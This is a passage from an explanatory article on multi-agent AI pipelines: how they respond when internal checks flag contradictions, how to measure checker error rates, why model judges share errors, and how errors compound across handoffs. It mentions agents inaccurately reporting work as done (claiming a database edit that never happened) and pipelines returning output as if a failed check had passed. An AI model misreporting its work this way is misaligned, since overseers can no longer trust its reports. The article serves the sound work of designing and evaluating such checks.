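# When a multi-step AI agent pipeline should stop after its own checks find a contradiction

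## What a pipeline of model calls is, and what can follow a failed check

An AI agent pipeline performs a task through several calls to a language model, with later calls using the output of earlier ones. Companies use these pipelines to write software, research questions and handle customer requests. Many pipelines include steps that check the work of other steps, and sometimes a check finds a contradiction, such as two figures that should match but don't, or a report that a job finished when it never ran. The system can then stop, ask a person, try to fix the fault, continue with a warning attached, or continue as though the check had passed. Its response depends on how its designers set it up, and often they haven't planned for a failed check.

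### The parts of a pipeline

A model call is a single request to a large language model, in which a program sends text and gets text back. The model works only from its training and the text in that request, so it lacks any fact that is in neither. A model can also request a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The program runs the tool and puts the result into the next call. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, where each result shapes the next step.

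*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. It calls a system a workflow if developers fixed the order of the steps in code. In a workflow, a programmer can write the stop into the code between two steps. An agent has to choose to stop or hit a limit set from outside, such as a maximum number of rounds. "Pipeline" covers both arrangements, and many real systems mix them.

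The simplest pipeline is a chain. For example, one call writes an outline, a few lines of code check that the outline meets some criteria, and another call writes the document. In a more elaborate pipeline, a lead agent divides the task among workers and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a pipeline of this kind. The lead plans the research and creates workers that search in parallel, each with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once). The workers return condensed findings, and the lead decides whether to create more workers. When the lead has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to places in the documents. As Anthropic described the system in 2025, its workers could not coordinate while they ran, so if two of them found different values for the same quantity,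 neither could detect the conflict.

A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. (OpenAI's developer toolkit uses the word more narrowly, for passing control to a specialist agent.) The output is usually much shorter than the work behind it, so doubts are easy to lose. *EAIR* (2026), which includes an audit of 100 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, describes a pattern that recurs across frameworks, in which a handoff omits an error or uncertainty and the next agent treats the matter as an established fact or a completed step.

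A check is any step that tests an output and either passes or flags it. Code can compare two numbers, but judging whether a paragraph follows from the document it cites generally takes a model. Checks pass some wrong outputs and flag some correct ones, so a flag is evidence of a fault, not proof.

### Two revenue figures

Suppose an analyst asks a pipeline for a report on a company. Two workers read the company's files. One reports annual revenue of $41 million and the other $48 million. A checker compares their results and flags the mismatch while another agent, the writer, waits to draft the report.

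The flag establishes only that the two figures cannot both be the company's revenue for the same year under the same definition. One worker may have misread a table, opened last year's file, or picked up a forecast. Both may have copied correctly from files that disagree, in which case rereading the files won't resolve the contradiction. There may also be no error in either figure. If one covers the calendar year and the other a fiscal year ending in June, the checker has compared two different quantities.

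This is an inconsistency between two outputs, which parallel work easily produces. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises developers to decide how they will combine results, for instance by majority vote or by deferring to the most specialized agent, before they run agents in parallel. Otherwise they may collect conflicting outputs with no way to resolve them. But a standard rule may not help. In the revenue case, a vote between the two workers would tie, and averaging their figures would give $44.5 million, which neither worker found.

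Other inconsistencies are between an output and something outside it, such as its source. For example, the worker reports $48 million and cites a page that gives $41 million. When Anthropic tested its research system, the model that graded the reports had to judge, among other things, whether claims matched their sources and whether the cited sources matched the claims.

An agent's claim about what it did can conflict with the recorded state. For example, an agent may report that it corrected the revenue entry in the company's database when the database still holds the old number. For agents that change stored data, Anthropic had success evaluating the final state rather than each turn along the way. This kind of check uses the database entry itself, not the agent's report.

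Finally, an output can conflict with a stated requirement. If the analyst asked for audited revenue, an unaudited estimate fails even if the worker copied it perfectly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. Asked for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, ChatDev produced a program with a small fixed list of words. The researchers then revised the request to explicitly rule out a fixed word bank, but ChatDev produced a fixed list again, along with some new errors.

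In the last three situations, the source, database record or requirement normally outranks the output, so the output has to change. (The source may itself be wrong, but that is a different fault.) When two outputs conflict, neither outranks the other, so someone or something has to compare each figure with its source file. If the files disagree, the pipeline needs either a rule about which file prevails or a person who knows.

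### Five responses to the flag

The system can halt and abstain. It ends the run before the writer starts and, instead of the report, sends the analyst a short statement that the workers found revenue of both $41 million and $48 million in the company's files, and that the system could not determine which is right from anything available to it. A run that stops with only an error code has halted but not abstained, because the analyst learns nothing about the revenue from it.

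The pipeline can pause and ask a person. It saves its state, sends the question to the analyst and waits. An analyst who knows that the larger figure includes a subsidiary sold in the spring can resolve the contradiction in a minute, and the writer then starts work with the right number. Pausing is also a halt, since the run stops before its planned last step, but the run can resume once the analyst answers.

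Repair means revising the output and checking it again. The lead might send both workers back to their files, or give a third worker both files and the conflicting figures. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) defines a repair as a pair, δ = (*t*, φ), where *t* is the step to return to and φ is the fix. The system restores its state as of step *t*, applies φ and resumes from there. In the revenue case, *t* could be the moment before the second worker opened its file, and φ an added instruction to use only the audited accounts. The system keeps the work done before *t*, so it has less to redo than if it started over.

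Lu and Zhang point out that one such intervention is often not enough, because a run may contain several errors and a fix may introduce another. They also assume that the system has no answer key during the search, as is normal outside a benchmark. If the recheck raises another flag, the system faces the same choice again with less of its budget left.

The system can also continue and attach a caveat to its output, stating what remains in conflict and what depends on it. The writer drafts the report, gives both revenue figures with the file each came from, and marks the numbers that depend on them. If profit was $5 million, the report should show both profit margins, 12.2% on the smaller revenue figure and 10.4% on the larger. A general notice that AI-generated figures may contain errors is not enough, because the analyst can't tell from it which line to distrust.

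The system can also return the output unchanged. The writer receives one of the figures, perhaps the one that came last in its input, and the report gives revenue as $48 million without mentioning any other figure. Sometimes the designers chose this because they considered the difference immaterial or the checker unreliable, and sometimes nobody programmed the system to respond to the checker's flag. In either case, the analyst can't tell the run from one in which every check passed.

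### Ending the run, withholding an answer, withholding an action

People who say that a system "should have stopped" may mean that it should have made no more model calls, withheld its answer, or refrained from some action in the outside world. A system can do one of these without the others. Suppose that the last step of the revenue pipeline emails the finished report to a bank.

The system could withhold the answer and let the run continue, with the writer completing every section of the report except revenue, where it explains why there is no figure. It could withhold the action but still give the answer, so that the analyst gets the draft with its caveat and the bank gets nothing. It could also end the run too late to withhold anything that matters, if an earlier step had already emailed the bank a summary containing the $48 million figure. A rollback in Lu and Zhang's scheme restores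 conversation history, agents' memory and tool outputs, but it does not recall the email.

Toolkits for building agents provide separate mechanisms for these purposes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks, called guardrails, on a run's inputs and outputs. In its example of an input guardrail, a positive result makes the toolkit raise an error, and the main agent never starts. An output guardrail can validate the final output or redact part of it before it leaves the system, which is a way of withholding an answer. Actions can require approval. When the model calls a tool that the developers have marked as sensitive, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The program receives the pending request and a saved state. After a person or a policy approves or rejects the request, the same run resumes, possibly much later.

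Setting up one of these does not give a developer the others. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Neither runs at the point where the two workers' revenue figures are brought together. For systems with a managing agent, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. That would protect the bank from a bad email but would leave the analyst's copy of the report unchanged.

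### What the 2025 failure taxonomy counted

Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early systematic count of how such systems fail. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, lists 14 failure modes. The runs they studied used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so the frequencies are out of date. The categories are still in use. Lu and Zhang built the 14 modes into the checklist that their repair system uses to diagnose a run.

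Human annotators started with more than 150 traces (full run logs) from five systems and no predefined list of failures. They labelled what went wrong, compared labels, and continued until they found nothing new in further traces. Three annotators then tested the resulting list by independently labelling the same five traces. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, two more rounds of five traces each gave kappas of 0.92 and 0.84.

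OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest. With worked examples in its prompt, it reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels and found 77% of the failures the humans had marked. That test used only the five traces from the third round of human labelling, which is thin support for a model that then labelled the whole collection. Cemri and colleagues reported frequencies from a little over 200 traces in the April 2025 version of their paper, and from 1,642 in the final version that October.

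| Failure mode | Share of labelled failures, April 2025 | Share of labelled failures, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| No or incomplete verification | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The percentages for all 14 modes add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the runs. The 6.2% therefore doesn't mean that one run in sixteen stopped too early.

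Premature termination means that a run ended before the work was complete. "Unaware of termination conditions" means that the agents kept going because they didn't recognize that they had finished. In the final figures, the second is twice as common as the first. Those agents continued past a finished task, not past a contradiction, so the difference isn't evidence that pipelines stop too rarely after a contradiction. None of MAST's 14 modes specifically covers a system that returns its output even though a check correctly flagged a problem, so MAST gives no estimate of how often that happens.

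It does show that many checks were too shallow to flag a problem. One chess program written by ChatDev passed every round of review and still accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agents had checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but had not tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate on its programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points.

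Later studies have found limits to both MAST's categories and its counts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) observes that MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, and that three of its modes, including step repetition, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. *MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 of the MAST traces in a larger collection and had a newer model search every run, successful or failed, step by step for less visible failures. Two people then audited 45 of the traces by hand and found, in 11 of them, 21 failures that the model had missed. Counts that rest on a model's labels, as most of MAST's do, are therefore probably too low.

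## Placing the checks and measuring how far to trust them

How a pipeline should respond to a flag depends partly on how often the check that raised it is wrong. This error rate varies with the kind of check, the information it is given and where in the pipeline it runs. A developer can estimate the rate from a few hundred labelled outputs.

### Code, a second model, or the agent itself

A check in code tests conditions written in advance. A single comparison is enough for the two revenue figures, and it takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. But a check in code misses any error its conditions don't cover. If both workers had opened last year's file and reported $41 million, the comparison would pass.

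A separate model can judge things that are hard to write as a condition, but its overall verdict may not reflect the problems it found. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), models reviewed 60 research papers, both in their original form and with five numbers in the prose changed to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews of the altered papers quoted at least one wrong number, though this probably overstates detection because a review can quote a number without noticing that it is wrong. The average score dropped by less than 3.5 points out of 100, so a pipeline that halted only on a low score would have carried on. It is safer to ask the model which statements conflict, and to recompute numbers in code wherever possible.

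In a self-check, an agent inspects its own output. It has context that another model would lack, but if it misunderstood the request, it will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that self-checks get much stronger when the agent looks at its work in a different form. Meiklejohn's example is the coding tool Cursor, whose agent writes code for a screen, runs the program, takes a screenshot and compares it with what the agent was supposed to build, which is a stronger check than rereading the code.

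Adding a second agent helps less if it sees only what the first one saw. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option in the coding tool Codex CLI that starts another agent to approve low-risk actions. The approving agent reads the same session context and relies on the same tools as the agent proposing the action, so a tool that silently returned a wrong figure would mislead both. Vaughan thinks this is often acceptable for routine automation, but doesn't count it as an independent check.

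### At every handoff or at the end

A single check at the end takes little work and covers the whole output, but by then several steps may have built on an error, and the flag doesn't show where it started. A check at the handoff between agents catches the error while the agent that made it still has the relevant material. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a group of agents that write research papers, reports that such checks stopped 85 errors in five runs, and that the agent responsible fixed each one within the same stage. Many of these errors were easy to define, such as citation keys that had no matching reference, and the largest group concerned page layout.

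Checks at handoffs can all pass while the combined result is inconsistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* analyses this problem for agents that combine probability estimates. In the revenue report, sales of $48 million, costs of $40 million and a profit of $5 million might each match a source page. Only a check that compares all three figures would detect that they don't add up.

Checking every step with a model is also expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that existing verification methods add a cost of up to 28.9 times on instruction-following tasks and 53.2 times on coding tasks. Later steps also have to wait for each verdict. Sherlock verifies only selected steps and lets later ones start before the verifier has finished. If the verifier then flags the earlier step, the system has to discard the work built on it, which is possible only if that work hasn't changed anything outside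 the system.

Some faults are present before the run begins. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes how to write a workflow in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and test whether its steps fit together under stated assumptions. Workflows that passed outperformed those that failed by 11.94% on average. This kind of check would find a step that needs an input no earlier step produces, but not a worker that opens the wrong file.

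It is therefore reasonable to put code checks at every handoff, since they take little compute, and to save model checks for outputs that many later steps use or that lead to an irreversible action. The finished output still needs a check against the original request. ChatDev's gain of 15.6 points, mentioned earlier, came from adding that kind of check.

### VeriMAP: the planner writes the checks

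In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested VeriMAP, a system in which the lead decides, before any work begins, what each handoff check should test.

The lead, called the planner, breaks the task into subtasks and records which ones need the output of which others. For each subtask it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds one or more verification functions. These can be short Python tests or plain-language criteria that a model applies. The planner never sees the benchmark's own tests.

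A cheaper model then carries out each subtask, given the instruction and the inputs but not the original task. A verifier runs all the functions for that subtask, and if any of them fails, the subtask fails. The model gets up to three attempts, and each retry includes the error messages or explanations from the previous attempt. If it still fails, the planner receives a record of what happened and writes a new plan, and execution restarts from the beginning. The system allows five rounds of this and then halts with a failure report.

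One of the test problems shows what a tailored check can add. It asks whether there is a value of *x* that, whatever the value of *a*, does not solve the equation (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and the worker returned both. Only 2 is correct, because the equation reduces to 16 = 0 at *x* = 2. At *x* = −2 it reduces to 0 = 0, so −2 is always a solution.

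A general-purpose model checker accepted the claim that both values made the denominator zero and passed the answer, as did VeriMAP's check on the same step. For the next step, however, the planner had supplied the original equation and a Python function that substituted each candidate into it. The function flagged −2, and the worker's next attempt gave the right answer.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a similar planning system that used a model as a general-purpose checker. Both planning systems used GPT-4.1 to plan and GPT-4o mini to do the work. Both models are now well out of date.

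| Benchmark | Single agent | Planner with general checker | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The tailored checks did far better than the general checker on hard programming tasks and competition mathematics. Their lead over a single strong agent is much less certain, at three tasks out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard and two out of 500 on Olympiads.

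Replanning raised VeriMAP's score on BigCodeBench-Hard from 31.1% to 40.5%, but it didn't help the system with the general checker, which almost never flagged anything. VeriMAP's advantage also depends on having criteria that can be written as code. For MultiHopRAG, the planner wrote almost all of its functions in plain language. When Xu and colleagues used o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 10 and 14.4 points lower on that benchmark, respectively, than the system with the general checker.

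### SeqCV: checking after a few words

A check at a handoff still comes after the agent has finished its part. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes SeqCV, which checks much earlier. The paper disputes the assumption behind many parallel pipelines that a subtask needs no information about the other subtasks once it has the outputs it formally depends on. In the revenue case, neither worker formally depends on the other, but their answers have to agree.

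SeqCV runs the subtasks one at a time, and each agent works from everything the system has accepted so far. After an agent writes a short stretch of text, several different models check it against their internal knowledge. If they support the text, the system keeps it and the agent continues. Otherwise, the system discards it and splits the subtask into smaller ones, which go through the same procedure.

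Yao and colleagues found that SeqCV, although it runs in sequence, got through more useful work than parallel pipelines because it didn't keep correcting the same misalignment. They report accuracy 30% higher than that of existing systems in the best case. The method seems better suited to general knowledge than to private facts. No outside model has data on a small company's revenue, for example, so agreement among models would add little. The method also depends on the models making different mistakes.

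### False acceptance, false rejection and J

A check can go wrong in two ways. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Discrimination, or *J*, combines them:

*J* = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

*J*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags minus the share of sound outputs that it flags. A perfect check has a *J* of 1. A check that flags 30% of outputs at random flags 30% of the wrong ones and 30% of the sound ones, so its *J* is 0. A check that passes everything also has a *J* of 0.

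Suppose that 80% of a pipeline's outputs are sound, and that its check has a false-acceptance rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. Its *J* is 0.70. Out of 1,000 outputs, the check would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

A flagged output is wrong with probability 160/240, or 0.67, and a passed one with probability 40/760, or 0.05. A third of the flags are false alarms, even though the check wrongly flags only one sound output in ten, because there are many more sound outputs than wrong ones.

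In general, if *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *A* the false-acceptance rate and *R* the false-rejection rate, the probability that a flag is right is

*w*(1 − *A*) / [*w*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *w*)*R*]

If the developers improve the pipeline until only 5% of its outputs are wrong, the same check is right in just 30% of the cases it flags, even though its *J* hasn't changed. A check with 30% false acceptance and no false rejection also has a *J* of 0.70, but all its flags are right. Developers therefore can't decide what to do about a flag from *J* alone. They need the share of wrong outputs and the two separate error rates.

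### Estimating the rates from labelled cases

To estimate the rates, a developer draws a random sample of outputs, has someone label which are wrong, and compares those labels with the check's results. A sample of 200 from the pipeline above might contain 40 wrong outputs, of which the check passed eight, and 160 sound ones, of which it flagged 16. The estimated rates would then be 20% for missed errors and 10% for false alarms. The sample has to include outputs that the check passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones shows how often flags are right but not how many errors the check missed.

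With only 40 wrong outputs, the 95% interval for the false-acceptance rate runs from roughly 8% to 32%, and the interval for *J* runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. A good pipeline produces few wrong outputs to count, so researchers often plant errors instead. ScientistCrew's test of its auditor used five planted citation errors and six planted errors in claims, along with 25 untouched items to measure false alarms, and was repeated three times. With only five citation errors, one miss lowers the detection rate for citation errors in that repetition by 20 percentage points. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones, and they can't be used to estimate how often the pipeline goes wrong on its own.

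The labels need checking too, especially if a model produced them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of models judged whether reviews had found planted errors, and one of the researchers repeated 132 of the judgments by hand. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, which raised the measured detection rate from 31.1% to 34.8%.

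A checker can have a high false-rejection rate and still miss many flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from leading journals. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 100% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. When each article contained one planted flaw, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Published articles can have real flaws, so the first range doesn't measure only false rejections. But a recommendation that a model makes for every article can't help identify the bad ones.

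The VeriMAP results allow a rough calculation of *J*. Xu and colleagues report the checkers' errors as percentages, which match the accuracy figures if these are percentages of all tasks. On that reading, the general checker passed all 53 wrong programs on BigCodeBench-Hard and flagged none of the 21 correct ones, giving a *J* of 0. VeriMAP's functions passed 17 of 44 wrong programs and flagged 16 of 30 correct ones, giving a *J* of 0.08. If those counts describe final outputs, they include only the errors that remained after several rounds of retries against the same functions. To learn how good a check is, a developer should measure it on first attempts.

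### Terminal agents checking their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did measure first attempts. It studied ten models working as terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted all 89 tasks in the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark three times.

For each run, three models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and classified the result of its next check. One of the three was also among the ten models under study. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official tests to determine whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it. The three models matched human-validated labels in only 77% to 87% of cases on a small test set, but they did not judge whether solutions were correct.

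The agents checked their first solutions 99.5% of the time. On average, they detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the correct ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.52. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

The gap is so wide mainly because just 31.9% of the first solutions were correct. These agents would have been right to trust their own flags and wrong to trust their passes. (They repaired about half of the errors they detected.)

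The stronger models were not better at catching their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8%, perhaps because GPT-5.5 made fewer obvious errors. Their *J* values come to 0.41 and 0.62, respectively. But the solutions GPT-5.5 passed were correct 64% of the time, compared with only 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, because GPT-5.5 solved far more problems correctly.

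These results also limit Meiklejohn's argument about changing the form of the work. Luo and colleagues counted a step as a check only if the agent got outside evidence, such as by running the program or inspecting a file. The agents still missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. They chose what to test, and a program can pass a test of one requirement while failing another.

### False alarms add up

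If a pipeline has 20 checks that each wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs, and they err independently, 64% of sound runs get at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). A pipeline that halts at any flag would therefore stop most of its sound runs. For it to stop only 5% of them, each check could wrongly flag only about one sound output in 390. With a 5% rate per check, the pipeline stops fewer sound runs if the checks tend to err on the same ones, and only 5% if all 20 always err together.

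VeriMAP has a mild form of this problem, since a subtask fails if any one of its verification functions fails. On BigCodeBench-Hard it made about 17 verification calls per task, which may help explain why it flagged around half of the correct programs. Xu and colleagues suggest weighting the functions by importance instead.

Stacking checks on a single output does help, because a wrong output has to get past all of them. If the check with 20% false acceptance and 10% false rejection is combined with a second that has the same error rates and errs independently, only 4% of wrong outputs pass both, but 19% of sound outputs get at least one flag. *J* rises from 0.70 to 0.77. It falls to 0.72 with a third such check and 0.65 with a fourth, because the added false alarms outweigh the few extra errors caught. These figures assume that the checks are independent, which model checks generally aren't.

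### Why several votes may count as two

Repeating a check with the same model reduces only the misses caused by random variation. Suppose the model passes 20% of wrong outputs. If every miss were random, three runs would all miss only 0.8% of wrong outputs. But suppose half the misses are outputs the model passes on every run, because it shares the misconception that caused the fault. Those make up 10% of wrong outputs, so three runs would all miss about 10.1%, and even a thousand runs would all miss at least 10%.

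Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, they found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

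In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Correlation between votes can produce this result. Under a standard formula, *n* votes are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes if every pair has correlation *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.44, nine votes are worth two, and a hundred are worth only 2.2.

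Agreement alone can't show whether two checks are both right or have both made the same mistake. If each passes 20% of wrong outputs, they might pass the same 20% or have no misses in common, so the individual rates don't determine how much their errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) covers 15 models and reports a guaranteed minimum of zero shared error for every pair of detectors tested. A developer therefore has to count how often both checks miss the same error on labelled cases. The study's detectors were simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula above, that would make nine votes worth 2.9 instead of 2.3.

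In the largest test on a realistic checking task, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences, and compared the results with the records of human reviewers. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. Together, all eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers and missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans.

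After the models had read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human ones, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news report on the study. In another test, nine models each made the final decision on a paper. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. The study compares the models with human judgment, which can also be wrong.

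There is some disagreement about the cause. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) analysed 27,842 test items and found that the correlation between models' failures almost vanished after adjusting for how hard each item was. On this account, models fail together mostly because some questions are hard for all of them, not because they share a particular flaw. This still matters when deciding whether to halt, because several passes on a hard item may still all be wrong. Zinner also found that severe conflicts between instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as likely, so a panel of models may be especially unreliable when the contradiction is in the task's own requirements.

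In both of Zinner's tests, giving each checker different evidence worked less well than swapping in a different model. A more modest precaution is to keep the checkers from seeing one another's conclusions too early. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a working paper on journal reviewing, argues for showing an AI assessment to only one of two reviewers, so that the other still investigates independently. For the revenue figures, a developer could give a third worker the files and the question, but neither of the earlier answers.

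## What happens to an error that is passed on

Every check misses some errors, and later steps then build on them. The simplest way to estimate the damage is to assume that a run succeeds only if every step is right, and that each step goes wrong independently of the others. If a step is right with probability *p*, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Twenty steps at 98% give 0.98²⁰, or 67%. For 95% of runs to succeed, each step would have to be right 99.7% of the time. (Voting at each step, which a later section covers, is one way to raise *p*.)

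*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the same idea to time. If an agent's risk of failure is constant over the length of a task, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Toby Ord, who proposed this model, has since revised it. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he says that the risk of failure falls as a task continues, so agents do better on long tasks than the model predicts.

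*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the opposite within runs. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents that made an error rarely recovered. The two results may be compatible, because Ord's rate is the risk of failing for an agent that hasn't failed yet, while the average accuracy per step includes agents that have already gone wrong.

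### What the multiplication leaves out

A later step may correct an error, or the error may not affect the result. If half the errors in the 20-step example are corrected or harmless, the success rate rises from 67% to 82%. Errors may also share a cause. Suppose the agent's only mistake is misreading the request, which happens in 2% of runs and makes every step wrong. Each step is still right 98% of the time, but the success rate is now 98% instead of 67%.

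*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software requests, shows how much multiplying per-segment success rates can underestimate overall success. GPT-5.5 completed individual segments 94.9% of the time, which predicts 35% success over 20 segments, but it succeeded 72.7% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from the grading, which covers only the final segment and the earlier results that later segments depend on. The rest seems to come from shared causes, since a model that can handle the early segments in one of the test environments can usually handle the later ones too.

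An agent's own mistakes can also be a shared cause of later errors, because they stay in its context and influence what it does next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes a split between runs that go fine and runs that go badly wrong, and says nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

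### From a figure to a conclusion

The multiplication also doesn't account for how an error changes form. Suppose the company's revenue is really $41 million, but the pipeline continues with $48 million. At first the error is a single number, which a check can compare with the source page. The next agent divides the $5 million profit by it and passes on a margin of 10.4%. No source contains that percentage, so checking it means finding the numbers behind it and redoing the division. The writer then describes the company's margins as "under pressure", without giving a number. A reviewer who sees only the report will find the description, the margin and the revenue consistent with one another.

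Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how much harder an error becomes to detect as it passes from one agent to the next. Their pipeline had a Researcher that extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst that calculated changes and ratios, a Writer, and a Reviewer that had no access to the filings. All four used GPT-4o mini. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. They then had GPT-4o search each agent's output for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and had a program compare the numbers with reference values.

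| Output examined | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when the Analyst turned the figures into calculations. Even in the Researcher's output, a plausible number was hard to catch without a source. Four other models detected 71–98% of the altered percentages there, but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. In one of Singh and Pawar's examples, Boeing's cost of goods sold is changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion, which a reader could easily believe.

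Both methods failed to find the same 23.7% of the errors in the final output. Singh and Pawar count these as errors that survived undetected, but some may have dropped out of the text. In a version of the pipeline that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without checks, only 65.9% of the planted values appeared in the Writer's output.

### The three escape rates

Singh and Pawar used the Gemini version to compare three arrangements. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check after the last agent. With the same check at each of the three handoffs, and corrections passed to the next agent, only 16.2% did. The checks flagged 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third.

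The experiment is good evidence for checking early, but there are two reasons to treat its numbers with caution. The check compared figures with known reference values, which a real pipeline can do only if it can look the figures up. The final check couldn't correct anything, so the experiment didn't test how well a late check works when the system acts on what it finds.

The 89.3% miss rate probably understates how well late checks work. It is a share of all 346 errors, but the earlier checks had left only 24.6% of the planted values in the Writer's output. If the third check flagged only values that were still there, it caught about 43% of them.

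The share of errors that escaped all three checks was 23.1%, barely less than the share that escaped the first check alone. Singh and Pawar's model multiplies the three rates, which would put the share at only 10.6%. The model's figure is too low because the later checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged, as expected when all three make the same comparison.

### A chain in which errors fade

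Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026). They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain. Each agent saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split every answer into claims and scored how poorly supported the claims were, from 0 (fully supported) to 1, using reference facts and a model judge.

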